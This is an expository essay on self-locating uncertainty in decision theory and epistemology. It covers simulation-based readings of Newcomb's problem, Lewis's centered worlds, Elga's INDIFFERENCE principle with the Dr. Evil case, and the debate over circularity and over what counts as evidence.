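# Subjective indistinguishability as the precondition for self-locating uncertainty

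## Why a predicted agent might wonder whether it is the simulation

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, even if one knows everything else about the world. For example, a passenger who wakes on a night train may know the whole timetable but not which station is outside the window. Philosophers measure this uncertainty, like any other, in credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. A stranger form arises when a person learns that somebody runs detailed simulations of people, including that person, and wonders whether they are the simulation. Whether that doubt is reasonable depends largely on whether the person and the simulation are subjectively indistinguishable, meaning that they have the same apparent memories and their experiences feel the same.

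A person who might be the simulation may have reason to act differently from one who certainly is not. The standard example is a puzzle about prediction.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

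| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers tend to find the million and two-boxers tend not to. Even if the predictor is right only three times in four, one-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000.

Each column of the table shows that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, and nothing the agent does now can change a forecast already made. Causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, therefore recommends two-boxing. If the agent has credence *q* that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Since *q* is the same in both sums, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every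 value of *q*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the reasoning behind this view, which is that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not just at evidence of one. Suppose a pleasant habit and an illness have a common cause, but neither causes the other. Giving up the habit would remove a sign of the illness without affecting the illness. Critics object that two-boxers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality.

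### When the predictor works by simulation

Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor makes its prediction. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". He proposed making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and watching whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. Lewis, a two-boxer, saw no reason here to change his choice, because what he took would not affect whether he got the million. He reached this conclusion without asking whether he might be the replica.

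The causal structure looks different once the agent asks whether it is the simulation. The predictor scans the agent and runs the simulation, in which the simulated agent deliberates in front of simulated boxes and chooses. Based on that choice, the predictor fills the real opaque box or leaves it empty. The real agent arrives and chooses only after this. The simulated agent's choice therefore determines whether the million goes into the box, while the real agent's choice determines only whether it also collects the $1,000.

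Now suppose the agent cannot tell which of the two it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the sum for an agent with credence 0.5 in each possibility. If it is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the box, and the real agent gains that million whether it then takes one box or two. If it is the real agent, one-boxing forfeits $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

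0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent uses the same decision rule that favoured two-boxing earlier, and only its beliefs about where it is have changed.

The simulation argument does not require a choice to affect the past. A reader of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that rediscovers the argument, objected that it did, taking it as an axiom of causal decision theory that a choice cannot affect an earlier prediction. One reply was that the simulated and real agents are two people making two decisions, one before the predictor acts and one after. Not knowing which of them one is resembles knowing from family lore that one descends from a famous person, but not whether one is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the simulation argument from the view of some philosophers who defend one-boxing by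 treating a decision as fixing both the agent's act and the prediction of it. On the simulation argument, the agent influences only one of the two and does not know which.

The argument also works with an imperfect predictor and with credences other than one half. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the box; on tails, the predictor simulates the agent and acts on the simulation's choice. This predictor is right 75% of the time. Theorists disagree about how the agent should then divide its credence, because there are two choosers on tails and only one on heads. Some put the credence in being the simulation at 1/4 and others at 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff under both, by about $249,000 and $333,000 respectively.

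### Who proposed it, and what they assumed

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson (2005) defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. An agent in front of the boxes can base its choice on any memory. In his example, the agent recalls an old grudge against a summer-camp counsellor over some hidden candy bars, counts the letters in a few words from the episode, gets an odd number and takes one box. Aaronson argues that a predictor who can foresee that choice could also foresee one based on anything else, so the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of the agent. The agent cannot prove that it is real by pinching itself, because the copy does the same.

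Readers questioned Aaronson's use of the word "copy". One pointed out that the predictor has to forecast only a single choice, so simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Another doubted that people have enough computing power to base a choice on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then gave a more careful version: the predictor must be able to foresee the choice and anything in the agent or its surroundings that might affect it, and so creates a second instance of the agent, at least at the moment of choosing. This is a weaker claim, because a simulation that is accurate about everything relevant to the boxes could still leave out the agent's sore shoulder, and an agent with a sore shoulder might then be able to tell that it is not the simulation.

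By his own account, the statistician Radford Neal had the idea first. In a footnote to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) mentions a paper he had written on it some twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He credits Aaronson, and a blogger who signed as "Count Iblis" in December 2005, with reaching it independently. Aaronson makes the copy part of his definition, whereas Neal argues that the only plausible explanation for such accurate forecasts is that the agent's brain was measured in detail and simulated. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a conscious mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, running the simulation creates a second conscious mind, and the agent cannot rule out that this mind is its own.

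Neal uses the possibility that the agent is the simulation to answer one of Nozick's best arguments. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would surely advise taking both. Neal replies that if the agent is the simulation, the friend may not exist, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation will advise one-boxing. The claim about the friend's advice holds only if the friend is also unsure whether they are in the simulation. A friend with proof that the room is real would still advise taking both boxes, and the agent would take both if it had the same proof. Neal's argument works as long as nothing the agent knows settles whether it is the simulation.

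Neal also separates the reliability of the forecast from the fidelity of the simulation. If a careless assistant garbled the results of near-perfect simulations before anyone filled the box, the forecasts would often be wrong, but the agent would have as much reason as before to wonder whether it is the simulation. Conversely, a crude model with no inner life might predict one particular habit very well without giving anyone a reason to think that they are the model.

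The simulation argument covers only those versions of Newcomb's problem in which someone simulates the agent, or in which the agent has some credence that someone does. One of Aaronson's commenters joked that once his solution became famous, a predictor would only need to check whether a person knew it and accepted it. Neal answers such suggestions by saying that anyone who wants to treat the puzzle as a paradox must explain how accurate prediction could work without simulation or backward causation. That demand is fair if the predictor never errs, but much less forceful if the predictor is weak. Lewis had calculated that with these payoffs, one-boxers and two-boxers already disagree when the predictor's average reliability exceeds 0.5005, which a questionnaire might achieve.

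### Cooperating with someone out of reach

The same reasoning extends to two parties who can never communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis argues that this is two Newcomb problems side by side. For causal decision theorists, it makes no difference if the two are psychological twins who think exactly alike, because they are isolated, so one twin's cooperation is evidence of the other's but does not cause it.

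Suppose the distant party simulates the agent and cooperates if and only if the simulated agent does. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Whatever the agent does, the other side's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 3, and whatever the other side does, the agent's own cooperation lowers it by 2. If the agent is the simulation, cooperating causes the distant party to cooperate, for a gain of 3. If it is the real agent, cooperating loses 2. At credence 0.5 in each, cooperating is better by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The real agent and the other party never exchange messages, and the only causal path runs from the simulated agent to the party running the simulation. LessWrong's entry *acausal trade* defines the term as cooperation between agents who rely on predicting each other, without reputation,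 retaliation or outside enforcement. The entry contrasts the theories that support such trade with causal decision theory, but simulation gives a causal reasoner a different reason to make some of the same bargains.

When there are several simulations, a causal reasoner's choice depends on what it expects the other copies to do, even if it has a high credence in being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. Theodora's choices resemble Dorothea's imperfectly, which Dorothea can model by supposing that on each occasion Theodora runs three simulations of her and follows the majority five times in six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one original, so Dorothea's credence in being simulated is 6/7. Cooperating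 with a probability of about 0.88 is then a stable policy for a causal reasoner, meaning that if she expects to follow it, she has no reason to depart from it. But defecting every time is also stable, because one dissenting simulation cannot change the majority among three.

### What the argument takes for granted

The arguments so far, and those that follow, assume that the simulation is detailed, has experiences, and runs through the moment of decision. If it had no experiences, an agent aware of deliberating could conclude that it is the real one. If it stopped before the decision, the predictor would have no simulated choice to act on, and an agent that found itself choosing would also know it was the real one.

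The other assumption is that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's payoff. Aaronson stipulates this. Neal supposes that the simulated agent has sympathy for the real one, or that the agent meant to give the money to a worthy charity all along, in which case both want the same thing. The LessWrong post rightly concedes that the theory may fail at this point, since the calculation depends on this assumption. If the simulated agent does not care about the real one, filling the real box is worth nothing to it, and the expected advantage of one-boxing becomes 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$500.

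None of this settles what the simulation must share with the agent for the doubt to be reasonable. Suppose the simulated boxes sit on a green table, while the table in the real room is brown. An agent who knows this can tell that it is not the simulation by looking at the table. An agent who does not know it learns nothing from seeing a brown table, even though no simulated agent ever sees one. Small differences like this in what the copy sees, remembers or reads might remove the doubt, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

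## How total evidence fixes the list of possible locations

An agent who knows that the simulated table is green, and who sees a brown one, can rule out being the simulation. This is like ruling out any other hypothesis, except that "I am the real agent" and "I am the simulation" may both be about the same world. A complete history of the experiment would describe both agents, their tables and their choices, yet either agent could read it and still wonder which one they were. To say exactly what the brown table rules out, philosophers need possibilities more specific than whole worlds.

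### Worlds with a marked inhabitant

A possible world is a complete way things could be. On a common account, to believe something is to place one's own world among those where it is true. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that this account leaves some beliefs out. In one example, which he borrowed from the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed description of the library. He learns more about the world from both books, but he cannot work out from them alone that he is Lingens or that he is on the sixth floor.

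In Lewis's example, two gods know every fact about the world they share. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) sets out the argument in general form. Each god is ignorant because he lacks some belief, and since he already believes every truth about what the world is like, the missing belief must be of a different sort.

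An opponent could reply that the gods are ignorant of a fact about the world after all, because there may be a second world exactly like theirs except that the two gods have changed places, and neither god knows which world is his. Lewis grants the second world but supposes the god knows it is not his. The god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on. Robert Stalnaker disagrees with this treatment and has argued that ordinary possible worlds can represent self-locating beliefs. Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, nevertheless expects that principles about self-locating credence would survive translation into other frameworks.

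Lewis's remedy adapts an idea of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat running from a dog towards a roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat safe on a roof and another caught by a dog. Whether the cat wants a world like that depends on which cat it would be. Quine therefore marked a point of space and time inside each world, and Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant. A *centered world* is a possible world together with a marked individual and time. The time is included because people can be unsure of that too. Lewis's insomniac knows that he lies awake all night on 13–14 February 1978 but still wonders what time it is.

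Very little of decision theory has to change. Credences and values attach to centered worlds instead of worlds, and the calculations stay the same. Lewis returns to Lingens, who has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor at Stanford and should go down, and the other is on a lower floor of the Widener library and should go up. If both go down, then in that one world the Stanford amnesiac gets out and the Widener amnesiac, some 3,000 miles away, does not. Lingens has to treat these as two possibilities because his problem is to weigh one against the other.

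### Listing, deleting and weighting

An agent's total evidence is everything it has to go on at a given moment, namely its present experience, apparent memories and background knowledge. To work out where it might be, the agent starts with all centered worlds, meaning every combination of a world, an individual and a time, and rules out those whose occupant would not have that evidence. The remaining centered worlds are its candidate locations, and it spreads its credence over them.

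The evidence has to be total because part of it can mislead. Bradley illustrates this with an urn in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*. If a fair coin lands heads, the urn holds one ball, which is equally likely to be large or small. If it lands tails, the urn holds one large ball and one small one. Someone draws a ball, and it is small. An observer who considers only the fact that the urn contained a small ball will think tails twice as likely as heads, because the urn always contains a small ball after tails but only half the time after heads. An observer who also knows that the ball was drawn at random will think heads and tails equally likely, because a random draw produces a small ball half the time either way.

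The deleting and the spreading fit into one rule. For a location *L* and total evidence *e*,

credence in *L* given *e* = *W*(*L*) × P(*e* | *L*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every location).

Here *W*(*L*) is the prior weight of *L*, the credence it would deserve without any evidence. P(*e* | *L*) is the likelihood, the probability that whoever occupies *L* would have evidence *e*. The division only makes the credences add up to 1, so credence in a location is proportional to prior weight times likelihood. Deleting a location amounts to giving it a likelihood of zero.

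Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) call the starting weights the "ur-prior" in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas writes the same norm for any hypothesis *H* and total evidence *E* as Cr_t(*H*) = Cr(*H* | *E*), where Cr_t is the agent's credence at time *t* and Cr is the ur-prior. This makes sense even if no agent has ever been without evidence. The weights represent the agent's judgements about how plausible each hypothesis is in itself and how strongly various kinds of evidence would support it. On this model, rational credences depend only on the weights and the agent's current evidence, so its earlier beliefs have no separate effect.

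The rule also applies to an agent in front of the boxes. She knows that the real table is brown and that the predictor simulates her once, choosing the colour of the simulated table at random, with a 1/4 chance of brown and a 3/4 chance of green. Before she looks at the table, she gives equal weight to being the real agent and being the simulation. She then looks and sees that it is brown.

| Centered world | Prior weight | Probability that its occupant sees brown | Product | Credence |
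|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table brown, she is real | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| Simulated table brown, she is the simulation | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| Simulated table green, she is real | 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/5 |
| Simulated table green, she is the simulation | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her credence in being the simulation falls from 1/2 to 1/5. Theorists who first settle the credence in each possible world and then divide it among the surviving locations get 1/8. Every likelihood in the table is 0 or 1 because each row fixes which colour its occupant sees. If she merges the two rows in which she is the simulation, the merged location has weight 1/2 and likelihood 1/4, and her credence is still 1/5.

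Suppose the agent sees a brown table, but the simulated table is in fact green. The simulated agent then sees something she does not, so its location is not among her candidates. She still cannot be sure that she is real, because for all she knows the simulated table is brown and a simulated agent sees exactly what she sees. Her doubt depends on which simulations her evidence allows, and these need not include the one the predictor actually ran.

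### O'Leary and Dr. Evil

In the tables case, the agent simply started with equal weights for the two people she might be. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga tried to show that she must. The paper begins with O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking, so the two will be subjectively indistinguishable. At 9:00 p.m. he is confident that his present state occurs only once in history, so he has one candidate location. When he wakes at 1:00, he knows that his state occurs twice, so he has two. He should then be unsure of the time, even though he has learned nothing surprising about the world. He remembers no earlier waking, but that doesn't tell him the time, because he would not remember one at 2:00 either.

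In Elga's other case, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to him that it has created a duplicate of him, named Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. At every moment Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message too. If, within ten minutes, Dup takes the actions Dr. Evil would take to deactivate his battlestation and surrender, the Force will treat Dup well. Otherwise it will torture him.

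Before the message arrived, Dr. Evil was certain who he was and did not care what happened to duplicates in a laboratory, so he might have planned to ignore any such message. Elga thinks he should lose this certainty when he reads it. Dr. Evil now knows that two people are in the state he is in, and his childhood memories do not help him tell which one he is, because Dup has the same ones. He should take seriously the possibility that he is Dup, and he should surrender. The Force can therefore get him to surrender without any means of reaching the moon, for much the same reason that a predictor's simulation can give a causal reasoner a motive to take one box.

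### Equal credence within one world

O'Leary and Dr. Evil have reason to be unsure, and Elga's principle, INDIFFERENCE, specifies how unsure they should be. It states that *similar* centered worlds deserve equal credence. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world, so that they differ at most in which individual and which time are marked, and if the marked individuals are in subjectively indistinguishable states at the marked times. Philosophers dispute what "subjectively indistinguishable" means. Under INDIFFERENCE, O'Leary should have credence 1/2 that it is 1:00, and Dr. Evil should have credence 1/2 that he is Dup.

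Elga rejects a stronger principle that drops the same-world condition and gives equal credence to all subjectively indistinguishable centered worlds. That principle would require you to give equal credence to the actual world, centered on you now, and a different possible world, centered on a brain in a vat whose state is indistinguishable from yours. Elga calls this absurd. People have many reasons to prefer one account of the world to another, such as its being simpler or explaining more. Builes points out that these reasons don't favor either of two locations in a single world. Both locations belong to the same overall story, and somebody occupies each of them whichever one is yours.

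The brain in the other world is still a candidate location, since your total evidence doesn't rule it out. Elga accepts this, but holds that a person may reasonably give such a sceptical hypothesis very little credence. He contrasts it with a story that Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that a program labelled MAINTENANCE MAN DUSTS BRAINS IN VATS is feeding them their sensations. If he is confident that some of these brains are in his own subjective state, INDIFFERENCE applies, because they share his world. If very many of the brains are in that state, he should be confident that he is one of them.

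Elga is uncomfortable with one consequence of the principle. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each set to be tortured if it surrendered. When he read the message, he would have thought he was probably one of those brains, and he would not have surrendered. The Force could have responded by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil by creating millions.

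INDIFFERENCE also depends on where one possible world ends and another begins, which can be unclear. *Against Self-Location* (2024) treats a whole multiverse as a single possible world because its universes can usually affect one another or share common causes. Builes considers the harder case of presentists, who hold that only present things exist. If a presentist takes a possible world to be the whole of reality, two people who live at different times never share one, so INDIFFERENCE does not cover them. It does cover them if a world also includes what did exist and what will. A predictor has to run its simulation before the real agent's boxes are filled, so a presentist who uses the narrower definition could accept INDIFFERENCE without giving equal credence to being the simulated agent and being the real one.

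### The coin-toss argument

Elga argued for INDIFFERENCE with three connected cases so that it would not rest on intuition alone. In DUPLICATION, researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in subjectively indistinguishable states. Al knows the procedure in advance and is unsure only which of the two he is. In TOSS&DUPLICATION, the researchers first toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then duplicate Al whichever way it lands. Since the toss makes no difference to the duplication, Al's credence that he is Al should be the same in both cases.

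With the coin added, Al divides his credence among four centered worlds: heads and he is Al, heads and he is the duplicate, tails and he is Al, tails and he is the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about what Al's credences should be.

- On waking, Al should have credence 10% in heads. He knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the coin.
- If he learned that he was Al, he should still have credence 10% in heads, because the duplication goes ahead in the same way however the coin lands.
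- If he learned only that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails, he should again have credence 10% in heads.

If Al learned that he is Al, only "heads and Al" and "tails and Al" would remain. His credence in heads would then be 10%, so "tails and Al" must have nine times the credence of "heads and Al". If he instead learned the either-or statement, only "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" would remain, and the same 10% means that "tails and duplicate" also has nine times the credence of "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities therefore have equal credence, and since tails has 90% in all, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 45% + 5%, or one half.

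Elga regards the claims about waking and about learning that one is Al as uncontroversial, and he defends the either-or claim with another case, COMA. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but the next morning they let only Al wake if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, which is the either-or information. Al's credence in heads was 10% the night before. Elga argues that waking gives him no news about the coin, because he was sure all along that somebody would wake in this state, so his credence should stay at 10%.

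Some readers may doubt that waking in COMA gives Al the same information as waking in the earlier case and then hearing the either-or statement, so Elga adds a version in which both men wake and the researchers put one into a coma five minutes later. A man still awake after that has the either-or information, and as the delay shrinks to zero, the case becomes COMA. In an appendix, Elga extends the argument to people who are unsure about many other things by considering only their credences conditional on being in one of two similar centered worlds.

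### The charge of circularity

The argument persuaded some physicists. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) quote Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens, who praise Elga for deriving indifference from innocuous principles where others merely postulated it. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo reply that the derivation is circular and that the circularity lies in COMA.

Al does learn something relevant to the coin when he wakes there, they argue. He went to sleep sure that he was Al and has lost that certainty. He has also acquired the knowledge that who he is and how the coin landed go together perfectly. How this affects his credence in heads depends on how likely he thought it was that he was Al. Call that credence *p*, as it stands in TOSS&DUPLICATION before he has the either-or information. Bayes' theorem then gives

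credence in heads after the either-or information = 0.1*p* ÷ (0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 0.5, the result is 10%, as Elga claims. If *p* is 0.6, it is about 14%, and if *p* is 0.9, it is 50%. For a coin that could have landed either way, the credence stays at the known chance only when *p* is 0.5. So Al should stay at 10% in COMA only if he already gives equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate, but the argument was meant to establish that he should do so.

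The charge succeeds against Elga's published defence. He argues that Al gets no news on waking because somebody was bound to wake in this state. Someone who gives extra weight to being Al will answer that his evidence is richer: *he* woke, he is probably Al, and Al wakes only after heads. Elga also opposes a milder view, suggested by Jim Pryor, that Al's memories should raise his credence in heads slightly above 10%. But the COMA case refutes this view only if equal credence is already assumed.

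In an email exchange reported by Azhar and colleagues, Elga answered that one can accept the either-or claim as a premise without defending it, provided that it has some appeal apart from INDIFFERENCE. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find that the claim has any such appeal. Both sides accept that reasonable people may differ about it. The argument is valid, but its disputed premise is about as doubtful as its conclusion.

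### Which locations are open, and how much each deserves

Azhar and colleagues do not object to INDIFFERENCE itself. They think Al may reasonably adopt it when he has no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo 2026) defends a similar principle on different grounds. It argues that, if a theory of the universe is correct, the expected share of observers who make correct predictions is highest when each observer reasons as if chosen at random from everyone who shares their subjective state. Suppose a hundred people share a state and ninety-nine of them are in simulations. If all of them bet on being simulated, ninety-nine win. This is a reason to prefer one policy for the whole group, but it might not persuade a Dr. Evil who cares only whether Dr. Evil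 gets the answer right.

Builes defends equal credences from the individual's point of view. Two exact duplicates are in indistinguishable rooms, and each knows this. A credence of 0.281 in being in the first room would be consistent, but any figure other than 1/2 seems arbitrary. Unequal credences would also force a strange disagreement. Suppose the person in the second room is about to be tortured, and you are fairly confident that you are in the first. Your duplicate has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so each of you is fairly confident that the other is the one in danger.

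Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects equal credence outright and argues that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A coin toss is a risk because we have good reason to assign it a particular probability, but Al has no such reason when he wonders who he is. When COMA ties the coin to his identity, the uncertainty spreads to the coin, and Al should perhaps respond with a range of credences, possibly the whole range from 0 to 1. Builes objects that, on the usual reading of such ranges, Al could not then be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Al. Weatherson also raises a case with infinitely many duplicates, where equal credences cannot add up to 1 in the normal way. Builes is willing to restrict the principle to finite numbers of duplicates.

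Dogramaci and colleagues examine a more systematic departure, Center Bias, which gives a location whose occupant is massively deceived a lower starting weight than an undeceived one in the same world. They are worried about cosmological theories on which most of the beings with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, momentary brains that form by chance and have random experiences. With equal weights, a believer in such a theory would have to either abandon it or conclude that they are hallucinating. If the bias multiplies the weight of a deceived location by 0.1, and Al's duplicate counts as deceived because he remembers a childhood he never had, then Al's credence in being Al is 10/11.

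This bias has its own drawback, since it can skew the starting odds of a fair coin. Suppose an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and dies, and somebody then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a deceived person is born on Tuesday in a white room bathed in green light. If it lands tails, an undeceived person is born on Tuesday in a green room. The three undeceived locations (Monday under heads, Monday under tails, and Tuesday under tails) seem to deserve equal weight, and the deceived one gets a tenth as much. Heads then has a starting weight of 1.1/3.1, or about 35%. With equal weights for all four locations, it would get exactly one half.

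These different views all divide credence among the same list of possible locations. Al's story could also include the researcher who made the duplicate and remembers doing it.

| View | Credence in being Al | Credence in being the duplicate | Credence in being the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's INDIFFERENCE | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Center Bias with a discount of 0.1 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0 |
| Weatherson's imprecise credences | a range, possibly 0 to 1 | a range, possibly 0 to 1 | 0 |
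| Azhar and colleagues: no figure compelled | *p* | 1 − *p* | 0 |

The zeros come from the likelihoods. Nobody at the researcher's location would have Al's evidence, so no choice of prior weights can give Al any credence in being there. INDIFFERENCE enters the rule only through the prior weights, which produce the disputed figures. The circularity objection therefore doesn't affect the claim that total evidence fixes the candidate locations. Anyone who wants to dismiss the worry that they are a simulation because of what they see or remember still has to show that the simulation would not see or remember it.

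Without INDIFFERENCE, though, an open location need not get any particular share of credence. Azhar and colleagues find no inconsistency in any prior credence that Al chooses. If Dr. Evil started with zero credence in ever being a duplicate, he would stay certain that he was Dr. Evil whatever the Force wrote to him, and Dup would be equally certain but wrong. If he were merely biased against being a duplicate, he would still have to take the possibility into account. In Newcomb's problem, for example, applying the same tenfold discount to the simulated agent lowers the credence in being simulated to 1/11, and one-boxing is still better by 1/11 × $1,000,000 − 10/11 × $1,000 = $90,000.

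Weatherson's remaining objection is about what counts as evidence, which affects which locations are on the list. On some accounts, a person who has hands has that fact as part of their evidence, so they can rule out being a handless brain in a vat even if the two situations feel exactly alike. Builes stays neutral by restating the principle to cover any two locations in the same world that are compatible with the agent's evidence, whatever evidence turns out to be. If Dr. Evil's evidence includes the fact that he is on the moon, Dup's location is not on his list.

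## What "indistinguishable" means and where it breaks down

From the inside, Dr. Evil and Dup cannot tell their lives apart, but philosophers disagree about whether people whose experiences feel the same always have the same evidence. Elga builds INDIFFERENCE on subjective indistinguishability, which also causes a problem in a long series of states where nobody can tell any state from the next but anyone can tell the first from the last.

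### Do duplicates have the same evidence?

Silins (2005), in *Deception and Evidence*, compares two men, Gary and Barry, who have the same experiences and beliefs. Whenever Gary has an experience as of two bananas in a bowl, for example, so does Barry. Gary is an ordinary person who is occasionally mistaken. Barry is a brain in a vat, as thoroughly deceived as anyone with Gary's beliefs and experiences could be. Silins calls them internal twins because they share all their non-factive mental states, the ones a person can be in whether or not their content is true. Believing that there is a banana in the bowl is non-factive, but knowing that there is one is factive, since nobody can know a falsehood.

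*Evidential internalism* is the view that internal twins necessarily have the same evidence, and *evidential externalism* is the view that their evidence can differ. Dr. Evil and Dup are internal twins, or near enough. If internalism is true and their shared evidence concerns only how things seem to them, neither can rule out being where the other is. Weatherson points out that Elga relies on internalism about both experience and justification, and that each assumption is rejected by at least one well-known philosopher.

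John Campbell denies that people in subjectively indistinguishable states must have the same experiences. He imagines two people in duplicate prison cells, looking at duplicate coffee cups, and claims that their experiences differ because each is an experience of a different cup. Dr. Evil and Dup look at different control panels, so on Campbell's account their experiences differ too. Weatherson infers that they are not similar in Elga's sense. INDIFFERENCE gives equal credence only to similar centered worlds, so it would be trivially true and would not apply to Dr. Evil.

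One can resist this inference, because Campbell's claim is about what the two experiences are, while Elga asks whether they feel the same. A prisoner who swapped cells in his sleep might have a different experience the next morning without being able to tell. If so, the prisoners are still subjectively indistinguishable, and INDIFFERENCE still applies to them. The issue is then whether the difference between their experiences is part of their evidence.

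Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what the person knows. Suppose Dr. Evil is on the moon and knows it. The case against INDIFFERENCE then goes as follows.

1. Dr. Evil's evidence includes the fact that he is on the moon.
2. Dup is in a laboratory somewhere else, so nobody at Dup's location could know, or have as evidence, that they are on the moon.
3. The likelihood of Dup's location is therefore zero, and Dr. Evil should have no credence in being there.
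4. INDIFFERENCE gives that location a credence of 1/2, so INDIFFERENCE is false.

Dup also believes that he is on the moon, but his belief is false and so is not part of his evidence. Perhaps his evidence is only that he *seems* to be on the moon, which is consistent with his being in either place. Dr. Evil should then be certain of who he is and Dup should be unsure, even though neither can tell by introspection which attitude he ought to have.

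Weatherson does not think this refutes Elga, who surely rejects both theories, and he admits that raising them without argument would beg the question. He concludes that INDIFFERENCE has a smaller audience than it first appears to, because followers of Campbell will find it useless and followers of Williamson will think it false.

### Why deceived people seem equally reasonable

Internalists usually reply with the new evil demon problem, which Dutant and Littlejohn, in *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false*, trace to a 1984 paper by Stewart Cohen. Cohen was attacking reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Someone whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon has mostly false beliefs about the world, so the processes behind those beliefs are unreliable. Yet if the victim has the same experiences as we do and reasons from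 them just as carefully, the victim's beliefs seem as reasonable as ours, and shared evidence would explain why.

Silins turns this intuition into an argument against externalism. He assumes that a person's confidence in a claim ought to match its probability on the person's evidence, and that a mismatch makes the confidence less justified. Suppose Gary knows that he had a banana with breakfast yesterday. He also knows his memory for breakfasts is not entirely reliable, so his confidence is 0.9. If his evidence includes whatever he knows, the probability of the banana on his evidence is 1, and his confidence is 0.1 too low. Barry's evidence is only that he seems to remember a banana. That might make the probability 0.9, in which case his confidence of 0.9 is right. Barry, the deceived brain in the vat, would then be better justified than Gary, who really ate the banana.

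Externalists may be happy for Gary to be better justified than Barry, but few would want the strange result that Barry is better justified than Gary. The same result arises in the battlestation case. Suppose Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon but cautiously has credence 1/2 that he is Dup. His credence is too high by 1/2, whereas the same credence would fit Dup's weaker evidence perfectly.

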